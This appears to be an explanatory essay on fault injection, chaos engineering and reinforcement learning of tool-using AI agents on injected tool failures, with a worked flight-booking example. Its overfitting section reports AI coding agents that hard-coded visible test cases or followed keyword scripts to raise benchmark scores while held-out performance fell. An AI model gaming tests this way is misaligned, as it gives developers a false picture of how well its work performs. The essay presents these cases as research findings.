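# Testing fixed software with faults and training adaptive learners on faults

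## Fault injection, chaos engineering and reinforcement learning

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault in a computer system, such as a lost message or a crashed server, to see how the system behaves. Engineers have long used it on machines that must keep working when parts break, such as railway control computers. Chaos engineering applies the idea to large internet services. Engineers run controlled fault-injection experiments on a running system, often while customers are using it, and try to disprove that it will keep behaving normally. Reinforcement learning, which comes from a different field, trains a program by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

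Some developers combine these practices when building language-model agents, which work by calling tools. The model writes a request, such as a flight search, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the result. The model then writes another request or a final answer. Tools sometimes fail, so developers test agents by making the tools fail on purpose. By 2026, some developers were also making tools fail during training.

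### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably rely on a system, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant without causing an error, and many errors stay inside the system without causing a failure.

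A hand-written program books flights for customers through an airline's reservation service, which becomes overloaded and does not reply. For the program, this silence is an external fault. The error is the incorrect state it causes inside the program, such as a process stuck waiting or a record that shows no ticket when the airline has issued one. The customer notices nothing if the program corrects its state in time, but otherwise ends up with no ticket or with two, which is the failure. Avižienis and colleagues add a condition that matters for testing: an external fault can do harm only where the system already contains an internal fault that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. In this program, the vulnerability might be a missing time limit, or a rule that resends the request without checking whether the first one went through.

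Waiting for real outages to expose such weaknesses works badly. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, point out that crashes are destructive, that an error can go unnoticed for a long time before it does damage, and that recreating the failure of a large system is very hard. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) makes a similar case for injecting faults into groups of AI agents that exchange messages, since many of the faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for.

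Hsueh and colleagues list four purposes for injecting faults into a prototype: to find its weak points, to study how it behaves under faults, to determine the coverage of its detection and recovery mechanisms (roughly, how likely they are to deal with a fault once it has occurred), and to measure how well those mechanisms work and how much they reduce performance. The usual set-up has an injector that causes the faults, a workload generator that keeps the system busy, a monitor that tracks what happens, and a controller that runs the experiment.

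By 1997, fault injection had two clear limits. It gives information only about the faults that engineers emulate, and it cannot supply figures such as the mean time between failures, because the experimenter chooses how often faults occur. Researchers also compared three ways of injecting hardware faults into MARS, a fault-tolerant computer from the Technical University of Vienna. Forcing signals onto a chip's pins was better for testing the error detectors outside the processor, while radiation and electromagnetic interference were better for testing those in the software. A team using only one of these methods would therefore have left some error detectors largely untested.

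### Chaos engineering

Netflix named chaos engineering and developed much of its method. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) explains that Netflix engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, so the company could not follow the old advice to install proven hardware and software and then leave it alone. It ran a service called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. Engineers came to routinely design every service to survive the loss of a machine. Netflix then ran exercises that simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region.

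*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement of the method last updated in 2019, divides an experiment into four steps, which the booking client can illustrate.

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. For the client this could be completed bookings per minute.
2. Hypothesise that the steady state will continue both in a control group, which meets no fault, and in an experimental group, which does.
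3. Introduce an event of a kind that happens in the real world. Here the reservation service stops answering requests from the experimental group.
4. Compare the two groups and try to prove the hypothesis wrong. If bookings per minute drop in the experimental group and hold up in the control group, the client has a weakness.

Engineers measure the steady state at the system's boundary with its users. Netflix counts how many users start a video each second, a figure that rises and falls so regularly over the day that its engineers can spot an unusual change by eye. They also watch internal measures such as processor load, but the hypothesis holds if people can still watch videos when one component breaks, whatever those measures show. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how practitioners use chaos engineering, found that the steady state, the hypothesis and the variation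 of real-world events were still the concepts that came up most often.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which Netflix came to use for these experiments. Its worked example is the bookmarks service, which stores the point at which a viewer stopped watching. Losing this service should only inconvenience viewers. To test this, ChAP makes two small copies of the group of servers that calls the bookmarks service, each about 1% of the original's size. It assigns a random 1% of active users to the first copy as the control group and another 1% to the second as the experimental group. ChAP tags requests from the experimental group so that all their calls to the bookmarks service return an error. Because both groups use fresh copies of the same software at the same time, a difference in video starts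 is more likely to come from the injected fault than from the time of day or the hardware. Since the experiments can harm real customers, they run only on weekdays from nine to five, together affect at most 5% of the traffic in a region, and stop automatically if too many customers have problems.

The safeguards under test were ordinary hand-written code. A timeout limits how long to wait for a reply. A retry sends the request again, ideally to a different server. A fallback is a sensible default, such as a list of popular films in place of a personal one. Because this code rarely runs, Netflix had less confidence in it than in the code for normal operation. The automatically generated experiments found several timeouts that engineers had set wrongly, and fallbacks which revealed that a service mattered more to the business than its owner had intended. In one experiment, ChAP added about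 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. All the threads in the program's fixed pool for such calls were soon blocked waiting, and for a while the program served every user the fallback. The timeout was far longer than the slowest 1% of calls normally took, and the fix was to lower it.

ChAP also missed a weakness at Netflix. The system had coped in an experiment where a certain service returned errors, but Netflix later had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find it. The service was equally unavailable in both cases, but it had failed in a different way, and the injection tool could produce only one type of error at each point.

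### How an agent learns from attempts

In reinforcement learning, an agent's behaviour, including when it retries a failed operation, comes from a policy rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The policy is stored in the model's weights and gives the probability of each action after a given history. The history contains the user's request and everything the model has written and received since. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. When it ends, a scoring program assigns it a number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable. The next attempts then use the slightly changed policy.

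*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to travel planning. The agent receives a request with a budget and preferences, and must produce an itinerary using six search tools, including one for flights. In the strictest version of the reward, a plan scores 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise; other versions add partial credit. A model with seven billion weights, already trained on about 1,200 successful examples, solved 19.7% of the test tasks before reinforcement learning. Training with a partial-credit reward raised this to 62.8%, without anyone specifying the change in behaviour step by step.

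The training algorithm there was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which many developers of tool-using agents employ. It compares attempts at the same task with one another. For each task the current policy produces a group of G rollouts (eight in the study), with rewards r₁ to r_G. Each rollout then gets an advantage, which in the usual form is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

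Suppose six of eight attempts succeed, with reward 1, and two fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failed ones. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by changing those probabilities. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the update also lowers the probability of a clever recovery during an attempt that fails for some other reason. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

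### Injectors between agent and tool

An agent acts on the world through tool calls, so they are a convenient place to inject faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes a test injector that wraps each tool and draws a random number at every call. Most calls go through unchanged, but sometimes the injector returns an error message without running the tool, or runs the tool and alters the result. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls are faulty. An explicit fault returns an error message, while a silent fault returns a plausible but wrong result. A transient fault may clear on a retry, while a persistent one lasts for the whole task.

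In Gupta's tests, the agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were transient timeouts and 93.75% when the only faults were rate limits, where a service refuses requests from a client that calls too often. Each figure is based on 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs, which is weak evidence for ranking the faults. The agents also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced.

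An agent can pass a fault-injection test without recovering from the fault. Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, made tools hang without ever replying. In every run that still ended correctly, the agent had worked out the answer itself and never called the blocked tool. Agents handled small corruptions of a tool's output worse, returning a confident wrong answer in more than half of those runs.

Fault injectors can be placed at different points in an agent system. *AgentCheck* (2026) places its injector between the agent and its tools, as Gupta and Iannillo do. AgentChaos, a test tool that Gou Tan and colleagues released in 2026, intercepts the language model's replies to the agent's program. It offers 65 fault configurations, and a fault can occur once, at every call, at random, or on the first three calls. Replies cut off at 30% of their length did more damage than crashes and timeouts, because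 the surrounding program detected a crash and retried but accepted truncated replies as valid.

The same kind of injector can also be used for training. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built one at Amazon that produces nine kinds of tool failure, including timeouts. They first used it to test seven models on ten sets of tasks. In 69 of the 70 combinations, the model completed fewer tasks with failures than without, though some of the smallest drops are within the noise. They then ran reinforcement learning with the injector in place. In each training episode, either retrying could work, the agent had to switch to another tool, or no route remained and it should stop and hand the matter over. Wu and colleagues also injected random tool failures during training, to find out how much instability the learning process tolerates.

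### The same timeout for a program and for a learner

Timeouts are a reasonable running example because they are common in these tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses seven fault types, of which timeouts have the largest share, at 30%. The booking in the example comes from one of Gupta's sample tasks, which is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 5 January 2026 for a passenger named Bob. The database holds two flights, priced at 500 and 300, and the attempt succeeds if the cheaper one ends up confirmed in Bob's name.

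The hand-written client searches, picks the flight at 300 and sends the confirmation request. Suppose it then waits ten seconds, retries once, and tells the customer that the booking did not go through. An engineer who injects a timeout at the confirmation step sees exactly this sequence. If there is a problem, such as the retry buying a second ticket, the engineer edits the code and reruns the experiment.

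An agent given this task gets a message that the confirmation call timed out, and its policy assigns some probability to each possible next step: call again, look up the itinerary to see whether the booking exists, take the flight at 500, report the problem, or tell Bob that he has a ticket. Smaller models have a poor starting point. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that they often repeat invalid calls after a tool-call error. The injected timeout is simpler than a real one. In both ReliabilityBench and Bench2Robust, a call that meets a simulated timeout never runs, so a retry carries no risk of a double booking. With a real timeout, the airline's server may well have issued the ticket before the connection dropped.

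If the developer has frozen the agent's weights, the injected timeout is a test, much as it was for the client. If the agent is in training, the reward for each attempt feeds into the next update, so by the thousandth timeout the earlier ones have helped shape its policy. The agent may have learned to handle an unresponsive reservation service, or only to handle that error message, from that tool, at the rate the injector produced it. Chaos engineers have practices for choosing which faults to cover, keeping old failures from coming back, and judging how much confidence a passed experiment justifies. They developed these practices on software that experiments do not change. The question is which practices still hold, and under what conditions, when the system learns from the faults.

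## What makes a system fixed or adaptive under test

A short argument explains why a passed fault test and a successful training run on faults are different kinds of evidence.

1. A test result describes the system that engineers tested.
2. In fault testing, the outcomes do not alter the system during the test.
3. In training, every outcome may alter the system.
4. So success on the training faults shows that the system fits those faults, and it is weaker evidence about other faults.

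Each step is roughly right. But software changes in response to tests more than the argument suggests, and developers can hold a learner still.

In symbols, let θ stand for whatever determines the system's behaviour: code and settings for the hand-written booking client, weights for an agent. Let s(θ, f) be the probability that the system completes its task when fault f occurs. The fault distribution D gives the probabilities with which an injector produces different types of fault, at different places, for different durations and with different wordings. The success rate under D is

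R(θ, D) = the average of s(θ, f) over faults f drawn from D.

A tester keeps θ constant and estimates R(θ, D) from a sample of runs. A trainer looks for the θ that makes R(θ, D) as large as possible:

θ* = the θ with the highest R(θ, D).

Neither testing a fixed program nor training a learner on injected faults measures the success rate under a different distribution, such as the faults a real airline's service produces. A fixed program that handles every injected timeout may still fail on the first malformed reply. Training also involves selection. Suppose a developer has a thousand candidate booking programs, each with an even chance of handling any given fault. A program picked in advance has about one chance in a thousand of handling ten faults out of ten, so a perfect score would be good evidence that it is better than a coin toss. But there is a 62% chance that at least one of the thousand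 gets a perfect score. If the developer picks that program because of its score, it still has only an even chance on an eleventh fault, even one from the same distribution. Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing by score tends to favor better programs, but the score overstates how good the chosen one is.

An injector that keeps drawing new faults makes it harder for a learner to fit individual faults, but the learner can still fit features that all the faults share, such as the wording of the error message.

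### What a fault test holds constant

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran a typical fault test of existing agents, injecting one fault per faulty run into the tools of an established benchmark. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detected wrong values.

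Percentages like these make sense because the trials leave the models unchanged. The order of the trials does not matter, and the average still describes the agents afterwards. A success rate over a thousand training rollouts, by contrast, averages over many slightly different policies, and the policy that exists after the last update produced none of those rollouts.

Even when the agent is fixed, a test result describes that agent in a particular environment. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome but differ in what the agent could have known. In one run, a later tool call may reveal the true state in time to correct the error, while in the other, no call ever reveals it.

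### Engineers learn from faults too

Software does change between tests. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* calls a weakness that an experiment uncovers a target for improvement, so finding one normally leads to a change in the software. Netflix also used faults to change its engineers' habits. According to Basiri and colleagues, Chaos Monkey was meant to get them used to designing for lost machines, and leaving it running ensures that new services are designed this way too. Taken together, Netflix's software and its engineers learned from injected faults without a training algorithm.

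This kind of learning makes tests less effective, as Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, explained in *Software Testing Techniques* (1990). His "pesticide paradox" is that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual". He adds that test suites also lose their effectiveness because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid the bugs they know about. This happens faster when the feedback is better and the programmers are more responsive. The software improves, but a clean result on the old suite becomes less informative, and Beizer warns of companies that tested a release long and hard, only to see it fail worse than any before it. The paradox is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but the same reasoning applies if the programmers are not human.

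*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) draws a related distinction between debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for failures so that someone can remove their causes. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on inputs with the same statistical distribution as in normal use and waits for failures to appear, which gives an estimate of reliability. Debug testing may improve the program a great deal, but it gives no technically defensible estimate of how reliable the program is after the repairs. Most chaos experiments are closer to debug testing, since engineers choose the faults to find weaknesses.

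### Repair tools that fit their tests

An automated program repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which fail, and searches for an edit that makes them all pass. GenProg, a well-known early tool, edits the program by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in it. It scores each edited version by the tests it passes, then mutates and recombines the higher-scoring versions until one passes every test or time runs out.

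*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) checked such patches against tests that the tool had not used. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The course instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers generated the other, mostly automatically, from a reference solution. The patches that GenProg produced using the instructor's tests passed all of those tests, but the median patch passed 75% of the other suite. Programs that had passed most of their tests before the repair were more likely to get worse than better.

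One of the programs was supposed to return the median of three numbers. A student's version was nearly right, but it returned nothing for some inputs whose median was the third number. GenProg, this time guided by the six generated tests, added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first (2, 0, 1), and there the third number is the median. The patched program passed all six tests but gave 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It failed two of the instructor's seven tests, whereas the student's version had failed one. In another run, with the same tests and a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. This patch also passed all six tests, and it is correct for any three numbers.

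This kind of overfitting does not require a neural network, since GenProg contains nothing like one. The students in the course also overfitted to the instructor's tests. They could submit their programs as often as they liked, but learned only how many tests had passed. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' final versions and the tools. Test suites with higher coverage led to better patches, but trimming a patch to its smallest working form did not help. Because the programs were tiny and the tools are old, the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

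The same pattern appears with language models. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) asked models to fix 449 real issues in Python projects, using tests that the same models had generated from the issue descriptions. The models' weights stayed frozen throughout. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since replaced by much stronger models, 229 first attempts passed the generated test, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the project's own hidden tests. For the 220 attempts that had failed the generated test, the researchers gave the model up to 15 rounds of feedback to revise the patch or the test. This produced 22 more passes, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests. These issues may have been harder, since the first attempts at them had failed, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. When the test was hidden and the model was told only whether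 its patch had passed, 8 of the 14 patches that passed still failed the hidden tests.

### AgentSWE: agents built against visible cases

The largest gaps come from a benchmark in which one agent builds another. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written requirements for new agents, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or querying databases. For each job, the builder could test its agent on two visible cases and improve it after seeing the score. The researchers then froze the agent and ran it on six held-out cases. In eleven runs, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases. These agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases, and one of them had the two visible cases hard-coded. The held-out average over all fifty runs was 11.2, so a high score on the visible cases did not identify the better agents.

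Overfitting is only part of the explanation. The held-out cases deliberately tested written requirements that the visible cases left out. Many of the new agents also did not work. Of the held-out executions that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

A second set of tasks gives a cleaner comparison. In these tasks, the builders improved an existing agent, and the visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The selected versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out cases. On one benchmark, two builders made their agents look for keywords and follow a prepared script for each visible category of task. The agents' scores rose by 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases, but each fell by about 15 points on the held-out cases.

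Some of the new agents also needed feedback to work at all. On PDF translation, builders with no visible cases scored zero on held-out cases, while builders with two averaged 34.3. On converting documents to slides, two visible cases raised the average from 4.2 to 33.5. With four visible cases instead of two, translation did not improve further and the slide score dropped to 15.2, though these averages are rough because each condition had only three runs. Withholding all feedback would therefore be a poor way to avoid overfitting. The developer needs some cases to improve the system and others to judge it.

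### Where the line runs

Whether a system is fixed or adaptive under test depends more on whether the results of a fault are used to change it than on whether it is code or a neural network. An injected timeout tests the booking client the first time an engineer uses it. Once the engineer has edited the client in response, passing the same test shows mainly that the edit worked.

A frozen checkpoint, a saved version of a learner whose weights no longer change, is a fixed system in this sense. It may respond differently each time it meets the same timeout, but the probabilities in its policy stay the same, so repeated runs estimate a stable quantity. The agent also reacts to events within an attempt, and may try something else after a timeout, but these reactions don't affect the next attempt if it starts from an empty history. Freezing should cover everything that could carry effects from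 one attempt to the next, which is why Wang and colleagues recorded the software environment along with the agent and verified before the held-out runs that neither had changed.

Freezing a system's weights does not make it fixed if test results can still influence it in other ways. An agent that writes notes for its future self, such as a reminder to check the itinerary after a timeout, changes from one test to the next even with frozen weights. Selection is a less obvious way for results to influence the system. A developer may save twenty checkpoints, run the same fault test on each, and release the one with the best score. Each checkpoint was fixed during its test, but the developer used the results to choose among them, so the winning score overstates how well that checkpoint handles faults, just as the best score among a thousand booking programs overstates how well that program does.

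Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, draw the same distinction after auditing research on repair tools and coding agents. A test that a model has used to revise a patch can stay in the final set of checks, but it no longer counts as unseen validation. They also note that if the set of patches is fixed, extra tests can only reduce the number that pass. If the repair tool searches again with the extra tests, they also influence which patches it produces. Similarly, a fault added to an injector is one more check for a frozen agent, but it changes what an agent in training learns.

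### How a repair differs from a policy update

Training resembles a fast form of debugging, since engineers and training algorithms both respond to feedback. Training and debugging still differ in two ways, both of them matters of degree.

An engineer usually starts from a diagnosis. The engineers who traced Netflix's blocked threads to an overlong timeout had an explanation that also applied outside the experiment, since any slow reply would tie up the threads in the same way. They could check it on cases they had not injected. But a diagnosis can be ambiguous. Frankl and colleagues argue that "the fault" in a program has no unique definition, because people identify it by the change that removed the failure, and countless other changes would have removed it too. Programs repaired with two such changes can behave differently on every other input. An engineer can also stop at the first edit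 that passes, as the students did.

A policy update makes successful attempts more likely without diagnosing why they succeeded, so it also reinforces features that had nothing to do with their success. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the trained models. When they were right 50% of the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two of three did. Following suggestions had often accompanied a correct answer during training, and in those runs it became more common.

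The researchers describe such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the change in its average level is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how strongly an output shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. The equation accounts for changes after the fact and does not forecast them. The runs also diverged under the same reward and the same mix of suggestions, so a developer could not have read the result off the training set-up. The model was very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

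The other difference is where the change is stored. An engineer usually edits a few lines in a known place. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning often leaves more than 70% of the weights untouched, but the weights that do change are spread across almost every layer. The same layers process every request, so an update after a failed booking can alter what the agent does elsewhere. The number of changed weights doesn't show how often this happens. A small edit to ordinary code can also have a large effect, as GenProg's patch to the median program shows.

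### The booking timeout, repaired three ways

Suppose the airline's service times out on the first two confirmation requests and accepts the third. As in the existing injectors, a request that hits a simulated timeout never reaches the airline. The test passes if Bob ends up with exactly one ticket, on the flight at 300. The hand-written client fails the test because it gives up after one retry.

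The engineer reads the log and sees that the client stopped retrying too early. A careful engineer allows more retries and makes the client look up the itinerary before each one. The change is confined to one part of the program, and a colleague can review the reasoning behind it. It also handles a fault that nobody injected, in which the connection drops after the airline has issued the ticket. A hurried engineer might only raise the retry limit, which would also pass the test.

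A repair tool like GenProg tries edits until the test passes. It could copy the line that sends the confirmation request, so the client sends it a third time. That does no harm under this injector, but in a real outage it could leave Bob with three tickets. The tool's search doesn't favor the itinerary lookup over this edit, but a developer can at least read the patch and object to it.

The learner makes eight attempts. In some it keeps resending the request, in some it looks up the itinerary between requests, and in the rest it gives up. Resending and looking up both leave Bob with one ticket and earn the same reward, so the update favours both over giving up, along with anything else the successful attempts had in common. The developer has no patch to read and has to find out from the learner's behaviour which habit it acquired. The habit may also carry over to hotel bookings or payments,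 which is an advantage over the engineer's edit if the learner learned to check before resending, but a hazard if it learned only to resend.

A different timeout would show which habit each system has. The tester lets the airline issue the ticket, drops the reply, and counts Bob's tickets. The same test works for the engineer's client, the tool's patch and a frozen checkpoint of the learner. If the developer uses the result to make the next edit or update, this timeout has helped shape the system, and the developer needs a different fault to judge the new version.

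## How reinforcement learning turns an injected fault into behaviour

An injected timeout becomes part of the history that the policy responds to. The update then depends on how the rewards of the attempts that hit the timeout compare, so the timeout does not by itself determine what the learner learns.

### One timeout, eight attempts

In the booking task, a service times out on the first two confirmation requests and accepts the third. The agent makes eight attempts. In seven, it gives up after one retry, tells Bob that the booking failed and earns a reward of 0. In the eighth, it sends a third request, gets the ticket and earns 1. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. The mean here is 1/8, or 0.125, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed attempt has an advantage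 of −0.125.

These advantages add up to zero. All eight attempts contain the same flight search, so the update raises its probability strongly once and lowers it weakly seven times, and these changes roughly cancel. The net effect is to reinforce whatever set the successful attempt apart, which here means the third request and any incidental difference, such as an apology to Bob. The update changes what the agent writes after reading a timeout message, but does not train it to produce such messages, because the agent did not write the message.

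If all eight attempts fail and the learner earns reward only by completing tasks, the group provides no learning signal, because no attempt contains a better response to reinforce. A fault that defeats the system every time is still very informative to a tester, because it exposes a weakness that someone can fix.

### The key and the hammer

An agent that has just seen a tool fail must decide whether to retry it or try something else, usually without knowing whether the fault is transient or persistent. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a text game based on this decision. The player has a few moves and two tools, such as a key and a hammer, to get past an obstacle such as a locked chest. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a small share of games (5% under the most closely studied rules),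 the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key produces the same message, "nothing", in both kinds of game.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the key will never work after it has failed k times:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ).

The probability π is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one try left, the player wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) using the key and π using the hammer, so the hammer is better once π passes about 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

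The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games, played by a script that switched tools with probability π(k). The models copied the script closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate after one failure, when the hammer was still the worse choice, to 10% and raised the rate after two to 77%. Under rules where the key was useless in 30% of games, one failure was enough to justify switching, and reinforcement learning raised the switching rate at that point from 67% to 84%. How long these agents kept retrying therefore depended on how often the training faults were persistent. A developer who sets that share for convenience also determines how long the agent will keep retrying, which may not suit the real service.

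All these models had tried the hammer fairly often before reinforcement learning began. In a further experiment, the researchers made early switching rare in the games that the models first learned from. When the models in those games switched in 1 in 23 decisions after two failures, nine out of ten training runs with small groups still learned to switch early. When the rate was at most 1 in 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even cut the small probability that the models gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

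Learning was close to all or nothing. Across nine pairings of obstacle and tool, the model learned to switch tools on none in 138 of 210 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in the other 19. In successful runs, it learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. In one run, the model never tried the alternative on one of the pairings during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

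### Counting successful groups

Two runs with the same settings could end in opposite ways, but a count made before training predicted the odds. Let q be the probability that the starting model, in a single attempt at a problem, switches tools and wins. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the chance of learning to switch was one in ten when this number was about 10, one in two when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

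Suppose a developer trains two agents on the same 500 booking problems, in which the usual confirmation tool stays down and the agent must find another way to book. Each agent makes eight attempts at each problem, or 4,000 in all. If the first agent initially switches methods and books successfully in 2% of attempts, each group of eight has a 14.9% chance of containing a success, and the developer can expect about 75 groups with at least one. If the second agent does so in 0.2% of attempts, the chance per group is 1.6% and the expected number is about 8. The curve that the researchers fitted to their game would give the first agent an 88% chance of learning to switch and the second a 7% chance.

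These thresholds come from the toy world, whose language has 108 words and symbols and whose largest model has 85 million weights. Even there, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. A large model that books real flights could need far more or far fewer. The reasoning behind the count is more likely to apply to such a model, because any GRPO run must produce successful attempts before it can reinforce them.

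The count also bears on how to divide a training budget. A second win in a group adds little to the first, so an agent learns more from many small groups than from a few large ones. Given the same 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. Repeating problems also helped, because each repetition forms a new group. No run had learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, but with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. So when training on a fault has no effect, the reason may be that the agent has seldom beaten that fault so far.

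### What injected failures cost

Injected faults also make some attempts fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a three-billion-parameter version of their travel-planning agent. During training, each tool call failed with a fixed probability between 0% and 10%, and failed calls returned a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers then tested the trained agents without failures. Test performance held roughly steady for training failure rates up to 5%, but at 10% it dropped clearly and training was slower and more erratic.

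The share of attempts that meet a failure is higher than the failure rate per call. The successful example plans the model had studied beforehand used about nine tool calls each. With nine calls, 37% of attempts meet at least one failure at a 5% failure rate, and 61% do at 10%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of successful attempts to learn from. The experiment does not isolate that cause, but they saw a similar collapse without injected failures. An agent trained only on the hardest trips, where success was very rare, solved 25.9% of the test tasks, while one trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard trips solved 49.9%.

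The test contained no failures, so it measured only how training with injected faults affected ordinary planning. It could not show whether the agent trained at 10% had become better at handling unavailable tools.

### Bench2Robust: retry, switch or stop

Purely random faults can also make an agent's reward depend on luck. If a timeout happens to clear on the next call, an agent that retries blindly earns the full reward. If the timeout persists, a sensible response may earn nothing. Chen and colleagues designed Bench2Robust to avoid this. Its injector decides at the start of each attempt whether it will be a retry, a switch or an impossible episode. In a switch episode, the injector blocks one of two equivalent tools throughout, so an agent that cannot look up a product by its number, for example, has to search for it by name. In an impossible episode, it blocks every route to completion.

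Random faults also hit 40% of the calls to tools that are not blocked. The injector allows at most five random faults per episode and two in a row on the same tool. After two in a row, the next call to that tool therefore never gets a random fault, which could teach an agent to retry more than would be justified with a real service.

The reward partly discourages blind persistence. A completed task earns 1, minus 0.02 for every step beyond the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. Making the same call three times halves the reward, and making it four times reduces it to zero. A booking that takes 20 steps would earn 0.84, or 0.42 if it included three identical confirmation requests. A failed attempt earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent carried out. Without this partial credit, every attempt at 38% of the training tasks would have received the same reward,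 so the agent could not have learned from them. But partial credit rewards progress on the task, such as finding the right order, whether or not the agent dealt well with the fault.

Training began with retry episodes only. As the agent passed set thresholds, the program added switch episodes and then impossible ones, ending with a mixture of 30% retry, 45% switch and 25% impossible.

The starting model, which had four billion weights, seldom recovered from faults by itself, so training had little to reinforce. Chen and colleagues therefore added a block of advice, called Bayesian Tool Memory, to its prompt during training. The advice lists the alternatives to each tool, rules such as retrying at least once before doing anything else, and estimates of how often episodes had still succeeded after each type of error with each tool. It made successful recoveries more common, and the training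 algorithm could then reinforce them.

They tested the model on 402 customer-service tasks that it had not trained on, with and without the runtime context. In one of the two tests with faults, the agent also had five extra tools that gave it other ways to get the same information. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, extra tools |
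|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Starting model with context | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| Trained model | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Trained model with context | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

With the standard tools, training alone raised completion under faults by 6.3 percentage points, while the context alone, a page of advice in the prompt, raised it by 16.8. Among agents that had the context, training added 3.9 points. Completion without faults hardly changed. Training therefore put some recovery behaviour into the weights, but the advice helped more without any training. A larger model, with eight billion weights, showed the same pattern with smaller gains. Each model size had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

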